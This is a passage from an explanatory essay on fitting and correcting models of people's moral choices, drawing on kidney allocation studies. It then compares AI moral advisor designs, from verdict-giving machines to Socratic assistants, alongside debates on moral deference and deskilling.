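The model predicts that he would choose A in about 55 out of 100 such cases, even though B would live longer and has a family to support. The weights also imply that, for this surgeon, one dependant is worth six years of life and knowing the patient is worth 26. He might well reject the second figure if he saw it, which is a good reason to use a model with weights that people can read.

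The overall size of the weights also matters, because larger weights mean that the person follows his priorities more consistently. If all the weights were ten times larger, the exchange rates would stay the same, but the probability of choosing A would rise to about 0.88.

To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the person's choices most probable. It can find a weight only for a feature that varied between the cases. The patients in the Duke studies were fictional strangers, so researchers could not use choices like these to measure the surgeon's favouritism toward patients he knows. They would have to describe some of the patients as people he knows, or use records of his real decisions.

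The formula allows only two outcomes, so the model needs an addition to predict that the surgeon would flip a coin. One simple option is to predict a flip whenever the two scores differ by less than a cut-off. If the surgeon's cut-off were 0.3, the model would predict a flip between patients A and B, whose scores differ by 0.2.

Finally, researchers test the model on cases it has not seen. Bass Connections, a Duke research programme, includes this step in its description of the project. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a separate model to 70 per cent of each participant's kidney choices and used it to predict the remaining 30 per cent. The standard weighted model predicted about 90 per cent of those choices correctly. That is a good result, but many of the pairs were probably easy because most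 of the patients had random features. A model can do well on average and still do badly on close calls, where the surgeon would want help. The participants in all of these studies were also members of the public with nothing at stake, not surgeons.

### Thresholds, interactions and rules of thumb

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg themselves doubt that each consideration has a simple weight. Having five children may be a reason to give a patient a kidney, but it may count for little or nothing if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. Researchers can add a term to the model for such a combination, but eight features make 28 possible pairs, and each extra term requires more data.

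Half of the 20 participants interviewed by Keswani and colleagues used a threshold or otherwise didn't give every unit of a factor, such as each dependant or year of waiting, the same value. Several cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Some ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

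If the surgeon thinks about dependants this way, and having any number of them adds 0.4 to a patient's score, patient B's score falls from 2.1 to 1.9 and the probability of choosing A rises from 0.55 to about 0.60. The difference would be much larger for a patient with six dependants, who would get 1.8 points for them under the standard model but only 0.4 under the surgeon's view.

Other participants followed rules of thumb. One looked at years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. Another counted three points in favour of one patient and two in favour of the other, then checked that the most important points favoured the patient with three.

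People also counted the same fact for different reasons. Some held past drinking against a patient because it suggested he would not look after the new kidney, and others because they thought he was responsible for his illness. Both groups could give past drinking the same weight. But if they learned the patient had been sober for ten years, the first group would have a reason to change their minds and the second might not. A model built only from their choices would not capture this difference.

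Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One first said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant should not matter, but later used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A model fitted to his earlier answers would have been out of date by the end of the interview, and his later view may have been better considered.

Twenty people are too few to show how common each habit is in the population. Explanations can also be unreliable, because people sometimes decide first and find reasons afterwards. A simple weighted sum might predict someone's choices well even if she sincerely describes her thinking as a series of rules.

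Cousins and colleagues tried to build a model closer to how people say they decide. The model first converts each feature into points, using a separate rule for each feature that it learns from the person's choices. The rule might be a straight line, a curve that flattens out or a sudden step, and it can depend on the value of another feature. The model then adds up the points and compares the patients as before. In the formula, a function h₁(x₁) replaces the fixed product w₁x₁.

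They also prove that a person's choices must fit this form if the choices meet certain conditions. For instance, it must not matter which patient comes first, and the comparisons of A with B and of B with C must determine the comparison of A with C.

On real participants, the new model was about as accurate as the standard one (90 per cent against 90 in one study, and 90 against 89 in another). Its advantage is that it can reveal patterns that a single weight would hide. For one participant, it found that going from no dependants to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependants. Nobody knows whether the participant actually thought that way. Simulated decision-makers provide better evidence, because the researchers wrote their rules. One gave a point to any patient who had waited more than six years. The new model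 recovered that threshold, while the standard model showed only that longer waits counted for more.

The new model still scores each patient separately, but some people decide by comparing the two. One interviewee gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Someone who considers dependants only when the years of life are close is also comparing the patients feature by feature, and separate scores cannot fully capture that rule.

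### When a rule should give way

In everyday life, people often start from a rule and have to decide whether to make an exception. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They analysed answers from 301 people, who judged cases set at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. One case was whether a customer who has dropped his spoon may ask for another without waiting. Another was whether someone may go to the front of the security line because her flight leaves in 20 minutes.

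The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied by degrees from case to case. If people applied a simple rule, such as that you may cut only if you don't want the main thing the line is for, nearly all of them would accept some cases and reject the rest. Participants also rated how cutting would affect the person who cut and the people in line, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. The worse these ratings were, the less acceptable people found cutting. Ratings of what would happen if everyone did it were the most strongly linked to people's verdicts.

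Awad and colleagues conclude that people consider what everyone could agree to, as well as rules and consequences. But the results are correlations, so some participants may have predicted bad consequences because they already disapproved. The order of the questions made no difference to the verdicts. This fits the researchers' guess that people weigh these matters whether or not anyone asks, but does not prove it.

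Their model has three layers: the facts of the situation, the person's evaluation of those facts, and a verdict that can depend on both. It expresses preferences conditionally, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. The kidney models map facts about patients directly to a choice. A middle layer could include considerations that aren't facts about either patient, such as what would happen if every surgeon favoured patients he knew.

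### The same question on another day

All these models rely on the assumption that a person's priorities are fairly stable. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

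When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people almost never changed their answers. On the three disputed pairs in the second study, they made their usual choice only 86 to 88 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model of their usual choices could not predict those answers more accurately than that. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. The inconsistency does not seem to be due to carelessness, because people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when the model gave the two patients similar scores.

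The standard model can explain some of this. If the probability of choosing A is 0.55, the surgeon will choose B 45 per cent of the time without any change in his values. It would be a bigger problem if the weights changed. To check, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 74 per cent for models of different people.

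Even for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule without exception, accuracy reached only about 88 per cent, because 60 choices are too few to pin down a model. That makes 88 per cent a better benchmark than 100. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 88 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide. Some of the gap could also come from random variation in people's answers to close calls, which the simulated person's answers did not have.

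A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. About a third of participants were relatively stable both in their answers and in the models fitted to them, and slightly more were unstable in both. For one type of personal model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group than in the stable one. Models of people in the unstable group also tended to become less accurate over time.

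Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have taken shortcuts because they were tired. An assistant should update its model in the first case but not the second, and the choices alone don't show which case it is. If the surgeon gives waiting time less weight in March than he did in January, the assistant would have to ask him why. Keswani and colleagues also conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

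### From one person to a group

A surgeon's AI assistant can use a model of one person, but a hospital needs a single policy. The simplest way to build a group model is to fit one model to everyone's pooled choices. Freedman and colleagues did this with 8,092 choices from 289 people. Their model gave a score of 1 to a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem. It gave 0.24 to the same patient with skin cancer in remission, and 0.003 to a 70-year-old with a history of heavy drinking and skin cancer in remission.

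In this version of the model, the probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. About 81 per cent of choices between the first two patients should therefore favour the healthier one. This does not mean that saving her is four times as important, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between plans that would give the same number of people a kidney. Even so, in their simulations, patients of the top-ranked kind received a match almost twice as often as those of the bottom-ranked kind. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made very little difference, so the results depended mainly on the ranking.

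A pooled model may describe nobody in the group. If half the staff give each dependant a weight of 0.6 and the other half give dependants no weight, the pooled weight will be somewhere in between, and both halves will disagree with it. Keswani and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model that they had trained on everyone's choices together, predicted individuals less accurately than models fitted to one person at a time. The comparison is suggestive, but the models also differed in type, so pooling may not be the only cause. (GPT-2 was learning to predict the participants here, which is different from asking a chatbot who should get the kidney.)

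Another approach is to model each person separately and combine the predictions, but the result depends on how they are combined. Suppose the models of three surgeons give probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 that the surgeon would give a kidney to patient A rather than patient B. If each model counts as one vote, A gets the kidney by two votes to one. If the hospital averages the probabilities, the result is 0.38 and B gets it. Voting ignores how strongly the third surgeon favours B, while averaging lets him overrule two colleagues who barely have a preference. Choosing between these methods is a moral decision that more data about the surgeons would not settle.

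Combining many people's answers evens out some day-to-day changes, but it can also make a weak result look firm. In one disputed case that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, 53 per cent of choices favoured patient A, and individuals departed from their usual answer about 14 per cent of the time. A hospital that followed the majority would give A the kidney, but if it repeated the survey a week later, the majority might favour B.

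## How could such a model correct a judgment instead of repeating it?

A model fitted to the surgeon's choices predicts that he will pick patient A about 55 times in 100, largely because he knows A well. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their method for correcting such models "artificial improved democracy". It is democratic in that it starts from surveys of what people think matters, though nobody votes. Researchers improve on the surveys by correcting the fitted models for ignorance, confusion and partiality, and a computer program applies the result. The method can be used for one doctor or a whole community.

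Each correction changes either the model or the data that go into it. In 2021 Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg called their ideas for these corrections rough suggestions and said they had not tested all of them.

### Removing what should not count

The simplest correction is to set the weight of a feature to zero if the person thinks it should not count. In the worked example, patient A gets 1.3 points because the surgeon knows A well, and patient B gets 0.6 for having two dependants. Without the 1.3 points for familiarity, A's score falls from 2.3 to 1.0, and B's stays at 2.1:

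P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.1)) ≈ 0.25

The recommendation changes from A to B. But some people also object to counting dependants, because it puts patients without children at a disadvantage. The result depends on which weights the designer removes:

| Weight removed | A's score | B's score | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Knowing the patient | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.25 |
| Dependants | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
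| Both | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

A designer who thought only the concern for dependants was a bias would produce a model that favours A even more than the surgeon does. Removing both weights still leaves B ahead, but by less than if dependants counted. In a closer case, where B stood to gain 18 years instead of 30, at 0.05 points a year, B would score 1.5 if dependants count and 0.9 if they don't, against 1.0 for A. The surgeon's choices and the formula are the same in both versions, so the designer's view of what counts as a bias would determine who gets the kidney.

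Surveys can supply part of the list, such as race and wealth, but participants in the Duke surveys were divided about dependants. For a personal model, the surgeon could decide for himself. In the interviews about kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues found a few people who worried that they were biased, for example that being parents led them to favour patients with children, and who hoped an AI would be more objective. Another participant thought it right to place a little more value on a life that supports other lives. Removing the weight on dependants would correct the first group's judgments by their own standards but distort the other participant's.

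*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a narrower rule that lets a system correct a preference that rests on a factual error but not one that reflects a moral disagreement. Designers who followed it could correct the surgeon's belief that A will take better care of the kidney but would have to leave his loyalty to A alone. This limits how far designers can impose their own morality, but it also protects favouritism that the surgeon himself would be ashamed of. If he has said that familiarity should not count, removing its influence seems justified even though he has made no factual mistake. The narrower rule is more attractive for features like dependants, when he has not rejected them as a consideration and other people merely disagree with him.

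A feature that everyone agrees should not count can still affect judgments through other features. Researchers can hide patients' race from survey participants, but if they show a postcode, people may respond to what it suggests about race or wealth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would therefore compare how often Black and white patients who are otherwise alike get a kidney, and adjust the model if there is a gap. That comparison requires data on race, so the designers cannot make the system fair simply by leaving that data out.

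Familiarity raises the same problem if the model learns from the surgeon's real decisions. Patients he knows well have probably also been waiting longer. If the designers delete familiarity from the records before fitting the model, the weight on waiting time will include some of familiarity's effect, and the model will still favour patients he knows. It is better to fit the model with familiarity included and then set its weight to zero.

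Some proxies also matter in their own right. A postcode has no obvious relevance to who should get a kidney, so designers can drop it. Waiting time is a harder case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that a patient may have joined the list later than others only because they had worse doctors and were diagnosed later. Dropping waiting time would remove that unfairness, but it would also ignore the years some patients have spent on dialysis.

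### Supplying missing facts

To correct for ignorance, researchers could give groups of participants different amounts of information, from none to a lot, and compare their choices. This extends Marshall's hypothesis about informed opinion from the death penalty to kidney allocation. If people give waiting time more weight after learning how long patients survive on dialysis, their earlier judgments depended partly on not knowing this. If they also consider the fact relevant, they have reason by their own standards to prefer their later judgments.

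The researchers could then apply the change to people who have not learned the fact. If learning it raises the average weight for a year of waiting from 0.05 to 0.15, they could add 0.1 to the surgeon's weight. But the average would also rise by 0.1 if half the participants raised their weight by 0.2 and the rest did not change theirs, and the surgeon might belong to either half. So the correction is more reliable for a group than for one person. When there is time, it would be better to tell the surgeon the fact and let him choose again. A prediction is most useful when he can't read a briefing, such as at 3 a.m.

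Errors in forecasts are easier to measure. *Constructive Alignment* suggests the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose the surgeon gives each of ten patients he likes a 90 per cent chance that the new kidney will last five years, and seven of the kidneys do. His score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, where lower is better. If he had said 70 per cent each time, it would have been 0.21. Overconfidence accounts for the difference of 0.04, and a system could correct it. The remaining 0.21 comes from chance and from differences between the patients that a single figure for all ten cannot capture. Correcting the overconfidence requires no moral view about who deserves a kidney, and it might reduce his favouritism if he favours these patients because he overestimates how well they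 will do.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest a similar use for informed consent. Cancer patients who join early trials of new treatments often expect far more benefit than they are likely to get. Some would join no matter how small the chance of benefit, and others would change their minds if they understood the odds. A model might help show which patients' consent depends on this mistake, although a doctor with time to talk could also explain the odds and ask whether they still want to join.

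### Confusion, order and wording

Confusion is harder to detect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest showing people pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features, or asking them to choose among many patients at once. If someone gives a feature much more weight when she sees nine features than when she sees three, the extra detail may have confused her. The model could then predict what she would choose in the simpler case.

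They admit that this pattern could also reflect a reasonable sensitivity to context. Two of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought that child dependants should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. Someone with this view might give dependants one weight when the screen leaves out the patient's age and another when it includes it. The extra information helps her understand the case better, and a designer who "corrected" her weights to match the three-feature version would lose that improvement. The designer could check for confusion by adding details she considers irrelevant, such as the patient's favourite sport. If those change her weights too, confusion is the more likely explanation.

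The number of differences also seems to be a poor measure of how hard a case is. Boerstler and colleagues repeated one pair in which the patients differed in all five features, and people made their usual choice 99 per cent of the time. People wavered much more on the disputed pairs, which also differed in all five. In the larger study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that answers were more stable when patients differed in eight features, seven of which favoured the same patient, than when they differed in four that were evenly split. People seem to have trouble when considerations conflict, and they can find such a choice difficult without being confused about it.

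The effect of order is simpler to correct. Suppose the surgeon leans by 0.4 points toward whichever patient comes first on the screen. In the uncorrected example, the probability that he chooses A is about 0.65 if A comes first and 0.45 if B does, so the order alone could decide who gets the kidney. Researchers can vary the order at random, estimate its effect and subtract it, which brings the probability back to 0.55.

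Averaging is less convincing for differences in wording. If one description of a patient's drinking is neutral and another is insulting, averaging people's judgments would still keep half of the insult's effect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would have the system predict what people would say if they saw both descriptions. That is a better standard, but it differs from averaging because someone who sees both may decide that one is misleading and ignore it. Researchers would have to show people both descriptions to learn how they respond.

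### What the surgeon does with the prediction

The surgeon still decides, and treats a mismatch with the corrected prediction as a reason to stop and think again. If he has chosen A and the model gives A a probability of only 0.25, he can see from its readable weights that familiarity accounted for 1.3 of A's original 2.3 points. He might recognise the favouritism, or he might remember something that isn't in the model, such as an infection that makes surgery too dangerous for B tonight, and keep to his choice.

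A mismatch is only modest evidence that he has made a mistake. A probability of 0.25 means that, even after correction, the model predicts he would choose A in one such case out of four. It does not mean that B has a 75 per cent chance of being right. A probability of 0.02 would be a stronger reason for doubt, if the model is accurate in cases like this one.

The model's agreement can mislead him too. The model learned from his own choices, so it shares any error that the designers did not correct. If he undervalues older patients even on good days, and nobody has listed this as a bias, the corrected model will undervalue them too, and he could mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

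The arrangement also depends on the surgeon being willing to reflect when the model's answer differs from his. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 17 wanted AI used cautiously, with considerable human oversight. But one looked forward to letting the computer do the "cold math" and following its answer without guilt. A surgeon who felt that way at 3 a.m. would formally be in charge but would leave the decision to the model.

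Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that such a system could work almost like a conscience. They think critics exaggerate the danger that people would find its mistakes hard to detect, but some of the Duke group's own experiments suggest that the critics are at least partly right.

### A prediction can help make itself true

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people respond to fake AI assessments of their moral values. Participants chose between kidney patients, one of whom always had a longer life expectancy and the other more dependants. The researchers told participants that an AI had worked out which of these they cared about, but assigned the assessments at random.

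In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, received an assessment and then faced the same ten choices in a different order. The assessment had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that participants had already settled on a rule during the first ten choices. In the second study, with 322 people, they therefore gave the assessment before any choices, after asking questions that an AI could plausibly have based it on. People told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the patient expected to live longer 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 45 per cent in a control group that received no assessment. The evidence for this effect was borderline (p ≈ 0.056 in a one-sided test). Telling people that they cared more about dependants made no clear difference.

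The third study, with 369 people, compared the AI with "expert psychologists". The control group chose the patient expected to live longer 40 per cent of the time. That rose to 60 per cent after a life-expectancy assessment from the psychologists, a statistically significant increase. It was 45 per cent after the same assessment from the AI, which was not significantly different from the control group. Assessments about dependants again had little effect.

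The experiments show that a baseless statement about a person's values can change her later moral choices. The evidence that this happens when the statement comes from an AI is weak, and it dates from before people were used to chatbots. A surgeon might also trust a model more if he had trained it himself on hundreds of choices and his hospital had approved it. He would probably see its reasons too, and an AI that gave reasons swayed people in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*.

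The surgeon's response to a wrong prediction can make it look right. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that, without bias, he would give no weight to dependants. He believes the prediction and stops considering them. His later choices then match it, and if the hospital adds them to the training data, the next version of the model will be even more confident. The hospital can reduce this risk by recording his judgment before he sees the prediction and training only on those first judgments. But earlier predictions may already have influenced his first judgments, so the hospital would also need to compare him with surgeons who never see predictions.

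### Checking a judgment that nobody has made

Researchers cannot check a corrected prediction against what the surgeon does, but they can test parts of the correction. For example, they could fit a model to choices that people make when tired and poorly informed, correct it for both problems, and use it to predict what the same people will choose after a night's sleep and a briefing. If the corrected model predicts those choices better than the original, the correction has captured some of the effect of fatigue and poor information.

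Such a test needs a control group that gets no briefing, because people sometimes change their answers without learning anything new. The test also cannot show that the later judgments are better, since they depend partly on what the researchers chose to put in the briefing.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas came close to testing corrected models in *From Weights to Words* (2026). They asked 450 people to make 20 choices in everyday moral dilemmas. A language model had identified ten considerations that might explain such choices, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about the values it seemed to reveal. One group could accept or remove each statement, and another could change how strongly it applied.

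Using these edits improved predictions of participants' other choices by 4.5 percentage points in the first group and 2.3 in the second, compared with models that used the same ten considerations but learned only from the choices. Participants also preferred descriptions of their values that took the edits into account. So people can tell a system things about their values that their choices alone do not reveal. This would help the surgeon explain whether he cares about waiting time or only about urgency.

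But the edits corrected the model's errors about the participants, and the experiment did not test whether anyone judged better. It measured success by how well the model predicted their actual choices. By that measure, removing the surgeon's favouritism would count as a failure, since he does favour patients he knows. Participants also saw the statements while still making choices, so some may have tried to choose in line with the values they had just accepted.

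In a parallel experiment on choosing films, participants could accept or remove statements about their taste. This did not improve the predictions, but participants still clearly preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves. That is a reason not to rely on people's approval of a corrected model. A surgeon might likewise be pleased with one because it describes the doctor he would like to be.

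### Ethics committees and hard cases

Hospital ethics committees face the same problem of checking as the surgeon, but have more time. In 2022 Meier and colleagues proposed an algorithm that would learn from committees' past verdicts and advise on new cases, showing how much weight it gave to values such as the patient's autonomy and wellbeing. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu replied in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (2022) that hospitals should use such a system only if it makes decisions more accurate and more transparent than doctors and committees can now. They call a decision accurate if it best fits the relevant values, given how much each should count in the case.

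They think the system could help with transparency. Committee members often have a strong intuition without knowing what produced it. If the system gives autonomy more weight than the members would, they have to say why wellbeing matters more in this case. They can then give the patient a clearer explanation, even if they reject the system's advice.

They are more doubtful about accuracy. AI can outperform radiologists at spotting lung cancer because its training data include early scans that doctors misread, labelled with diagnoses that later tests confirmed. No later test shows whether a committee's verdict was right, so a system trained only on verdicts can at best match the committees. That would still be useful when no committee can meet in time. Combining the verdicts of many committees might even out the mistakes of any one of them, but it would not remove a mistake that most of them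 make.

The training cases also tend to be ones that committees could settle. It is fairly clear that doctors should operate on an unconscious adult if the surgery is painful but very likely to save his life, but much less clear whether a child should endure three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, as in the British case of Charlie Gard. The weight that pain deserves in the easy case may not carry over to the hard one, whereas a cancer in one patient's scan will probably look similar in another's. The kidney models have the same weakness, since they do best on pairs where one patient clearly has the stronger claim.

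Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that in hard cases a system could show which weights favour continuing treatment and which favour stopping. The committee would then know what it was disagreeing about, without having to pretend that the system had found the answer. The kidney model could similarly show the surgeon that B wins if dependants count and that A is slightly ahead if they don't.

Another, more ambitious proposal is to train a system on a very large number of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases. People handle such cases well, but when they read a long clinical history, their attention shifts from one consideration to another and their intuitions shift with it. A system that had learned how people respond separately to harm, consent and fairness might combine those responses more consistently than a committee could. Researchers would first have to check that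 the simple judgments don't depend on irrelevant details of wording.

This approach faces the objection that Demaree-Cotton and colleagues raise against Meier and colleagues. Moving from simple cases to complex ones assumes that considerations combine the same way in both, and the kidney interviews suggest that they often don't. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues hope that a varied enough set of simple cases would teach the system how considerations interact. Researchers could test this on complex cases where committees broadly agree, but matching those committees' judgments would provide little evidence of how well the system handles a case like Charlie Gard's, where the committee wanted help because its members could not agree.

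## Should an assistant give verdicts, ask questions or set an example?

The kidney model gives the surgeon a prediction to compare with his own choice. Other designs give the user a verdict, and some give no answer. The design matters because someone who follows a machine's good advice may act better that day without getting better at moral judgment.

The designs are easier to compare using an everyday case, such as the choice between a steak and a vegan pizza in *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024). Suppose a woman faces this choice at her father's birthday dinner. She thinks farmers treat most cattle cruelly, but her father has been looking forward to sharing a large steak with her and will be hurt if she refuses.

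| Design | What she supplies | What she gets back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that replaces her judgment | Nothing | An instruction, such as to order the pizza | The machine |
| Artificial moral advisor | Her values | Advice, or a ranking of the dishes by how well they fit those values | She does, by accepting or rejecting the advice |
| Socratic assistant | A first answer and her reasons | Questions about her facts, concepts and logic | She does, after defending or revising her answer |
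| Personalised language model | Her writings and records of past choices | A description of what she seems to value | She does |
| Group of AI mentors | A question and her side of the argument | Arguments from different moral traditions | She does, ideally after talking to other people too |

### Doing as the machine says

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) use the term "exhaustive enhancement" for systems that take over moral decisions completely. A brain implant might make the woman order the pizza, or a government might penalise anyone who ignores the machine's instructions. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in 2001, arguing that humans should let morally superior robots replace them.

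Supporters point out that such machines would be consistent and tireless, and would not favour their own group. But strict impartiality would settle part of this dilemma in advance, because the machine would give her father's disappointment no more weight than a stranger's, and she still has to decide whether she may give it more.

Lara and Deckers object that designers would have to choose a moral theory that many users reject. Copying public opinion would not solve this, because a survey of more than two million people about driverless cars found that moral judgments varied between cultures. A system with authority over everyone could also stop moral progress. One built in the nineteenth century might have enforced the views of the time on slavery and the role of women.

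Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, add that people could not check such a machine if they stopped making moral judgments themselves. They also mention Rosa Parks, who broke the law in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. A machine that consistently followed the laws and norms of the time would have told her to give it up.

Lara and Deckers' claim that computers cannot be sensitive to new moral facts is less convincing. They imagine a man who finds unknown animals that look like mussels and prepares to boil them, until one speaks to him. They expect a computer to keep treating the animals as mussels. A current chatbot would probably not make that mistake, and its advice could be sound even if it feels nothing for the animals. The stronger objections concern who chooses the machine's values and who could correct them.

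### Advice based on her own values

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor leaves the choice to the user. They compare it to a phone app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby, except that it also applies moral criteria. When they wrote, a simple version already existed in an American app that listed restaurants serving vegan dishes, vegetarian dishes or humanely raised meat.

Someone without a worked-out moral theory could answer questions about what she finds acceptable, and the advisor would derive rules from her answers. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts helped program. People who are close could share the software, so that her advisor could remind her, for example, what matters to her father.

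The advisor would help her most if she were missing a fact. It might find that the restaurant buys its beef from a farm with high welfare standards, which would remove much of the conflict. If the beef came from a farm she would condemn, the advice would depend on how much weight she had given to animals and to family.

Lara and Deckers object that she would not need to understand how the advice follows from her values. If her phone died, she might choose no better than before. She would also have little reason to reconsider her values, since people are already reluctant to change them and may be more so when a seemingly reliable machine bases its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their similar system might encourage deference more than deeper reflection.

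Giubilini and Savulescu reply that advice she dislikes would make her think again about her principles. But this only works if the advice surprises her. If she gave family loyalty a high weight years ago, the advisor may keep approving the steak and never give her a reason to revisit that weight. The advisor could help by showing how small a change would reverse its advice.

### What is wrong with taking someone's word for it?

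Moral deference means adopting a moral view because an advisor holds it, not because one sees the reasons for it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) uses the example of eating meat to show why such deference seems puzzling. Nobody objects if a woman trusts a friend about whether animals can suffer. It seems stranger for her to ask the friend whether eating meat is permissible, believe the answer and act on it.

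Hills's explanation, according to Landes and colleagues, is that deference can give people moral knowledge without moral understanding, which Rodríguez-López and Rueda also value. If a friend tells the woman that eating steak is wrong, she knows not to order it, but she doesn't know what to think about eggs, leather or meat from an animal that died of old age.

Other critics of deference raise different objections. Fileva argues that communities correct their moral mistakes only if their members think for themselves, so someone who always defers is free-riding on everyone else. Howell thinks deference makes it harder to develop a good character. A person who becomes vegan only because a philosopher friend said she should behaves as a compassionate person might, but she may not care about animals.

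*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that trusting others on moral questions is no more problematic than trusting them on anything else. *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* repeats one of Sliwa's examples. Tom and Sara are planning their wedding, and Sara's family has offered less than half the cost. They are unsure whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier family for more, so they consult a friend whose judgment they trust. This seems sensible, especially since they would gain from one of the answers and their friend would not.

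Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that people can take reasons on trust as well as verdicts. This is their reply to a critic who might say that Tom and Sara should ask for the friend's reasons and judge those. They also report Tobias Steinig's objection that passing on reasons is argument or instruction, not testimony. Whatever we call it, an assistant that offers reasons gives its user something to examine, although she may accept them as uncritically as a verdict.

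The defenders of deference seem right about many individual decisions. If the woman can't work out what to do and ignores a wiser friend for the sake of her own moral growth, the cattle or her father suffer for her mistakes. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar point about two people with the same faults. Alison spends years becoming honest and tolerant, while Beth gets the same character from a pill. Alison may deserve more praise, but that does not help the people she mistreats in the meantime. Gordon and colleagues think that realistic tools, including Socratic AI, would largely avoid this conflict by supporting a person's own reflection.

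The critics have a stronger case against habitual deference, because the loss of understanding adds up. The example of the wise friend applies to AI only if users have similar grounds for trust. The woman has seen for years how her friend treats people, and the friend may know her father. People may instead trust a chatbot for its likeable manner, which would be a poor reason to take moral advice from anyone. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, asked 758 people to imagine seeking a chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas. Those who found the chatbot more likeable, or saw it as more autonomous and intentional, also tended to see it as more moral. These correlations come from imagined conversations and do not establish that likeability causes trust.

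### Does moral skill fade without practice?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to judge moral questions because they lack practice. The argument is that an assistant that judges for people takes that practice away. How much practice they would lose depends on how often they use it. Someone who consults an assistant once a month still makes moral judgments every day at work and at home.

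Landes and colleagues support the argument with a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, which reported that habitual GPS use harmed people's spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The study makes it plausible that relying on a machine can weaken a mental skill, but it is not evidence about moral judgment. Moral judgment also involves noticing that there is a problem, which the woman still has to do before she can ask for advice.

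An example from Volkman and Gabriels shows, by contrast, that people can learn from a machine that gives them answers without explanations, at least if they want to learn and study the answers. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, using a move that experts first took for a mistake. Human players then began trying out the program's new moves. But Go players can see who wins, whereas the woman gets no comparable sign that she ordered the right dish.

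To test for moral deskilling directly, researchers could follow regular users for months, take the assistant away, and compare them with non-users on unfamiliar cases. They could measure how many relevant considerations people notice and how well they explain their verdicts. This test could not settle Vallor's further claim that moral skills are valuable in themselves. If she is right, people who lose these skills cannot make up for it by using the time they save to get better at something else, such as cooking.

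### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers instead propose a Socratic assistant, which would give its user practice in moral reasoning. The user would always propose an answer first, the system would examine her reasoning, and she would always make the final decision.

Suppose she says she will have the steak because family comes first. The assistant could ask whether her father has said he would be hurt, and what she means when she calls farming cruel. It could test her principle by asking whether she would also lie to the police for him. It could outline the main philosophical positions on eating meat, or warn her that hunger may be affecting her judgment. If she chose the pizza, it could suggest telling her father before the waiter arrives.

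Older teaching programs partly inspired Lara and Deckers. One covered the real case of Dax Cowart, who had severe burns and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and his doctor. The program periodically asked them whether to grant his request, then showed them information and perspectives that might change their minds.

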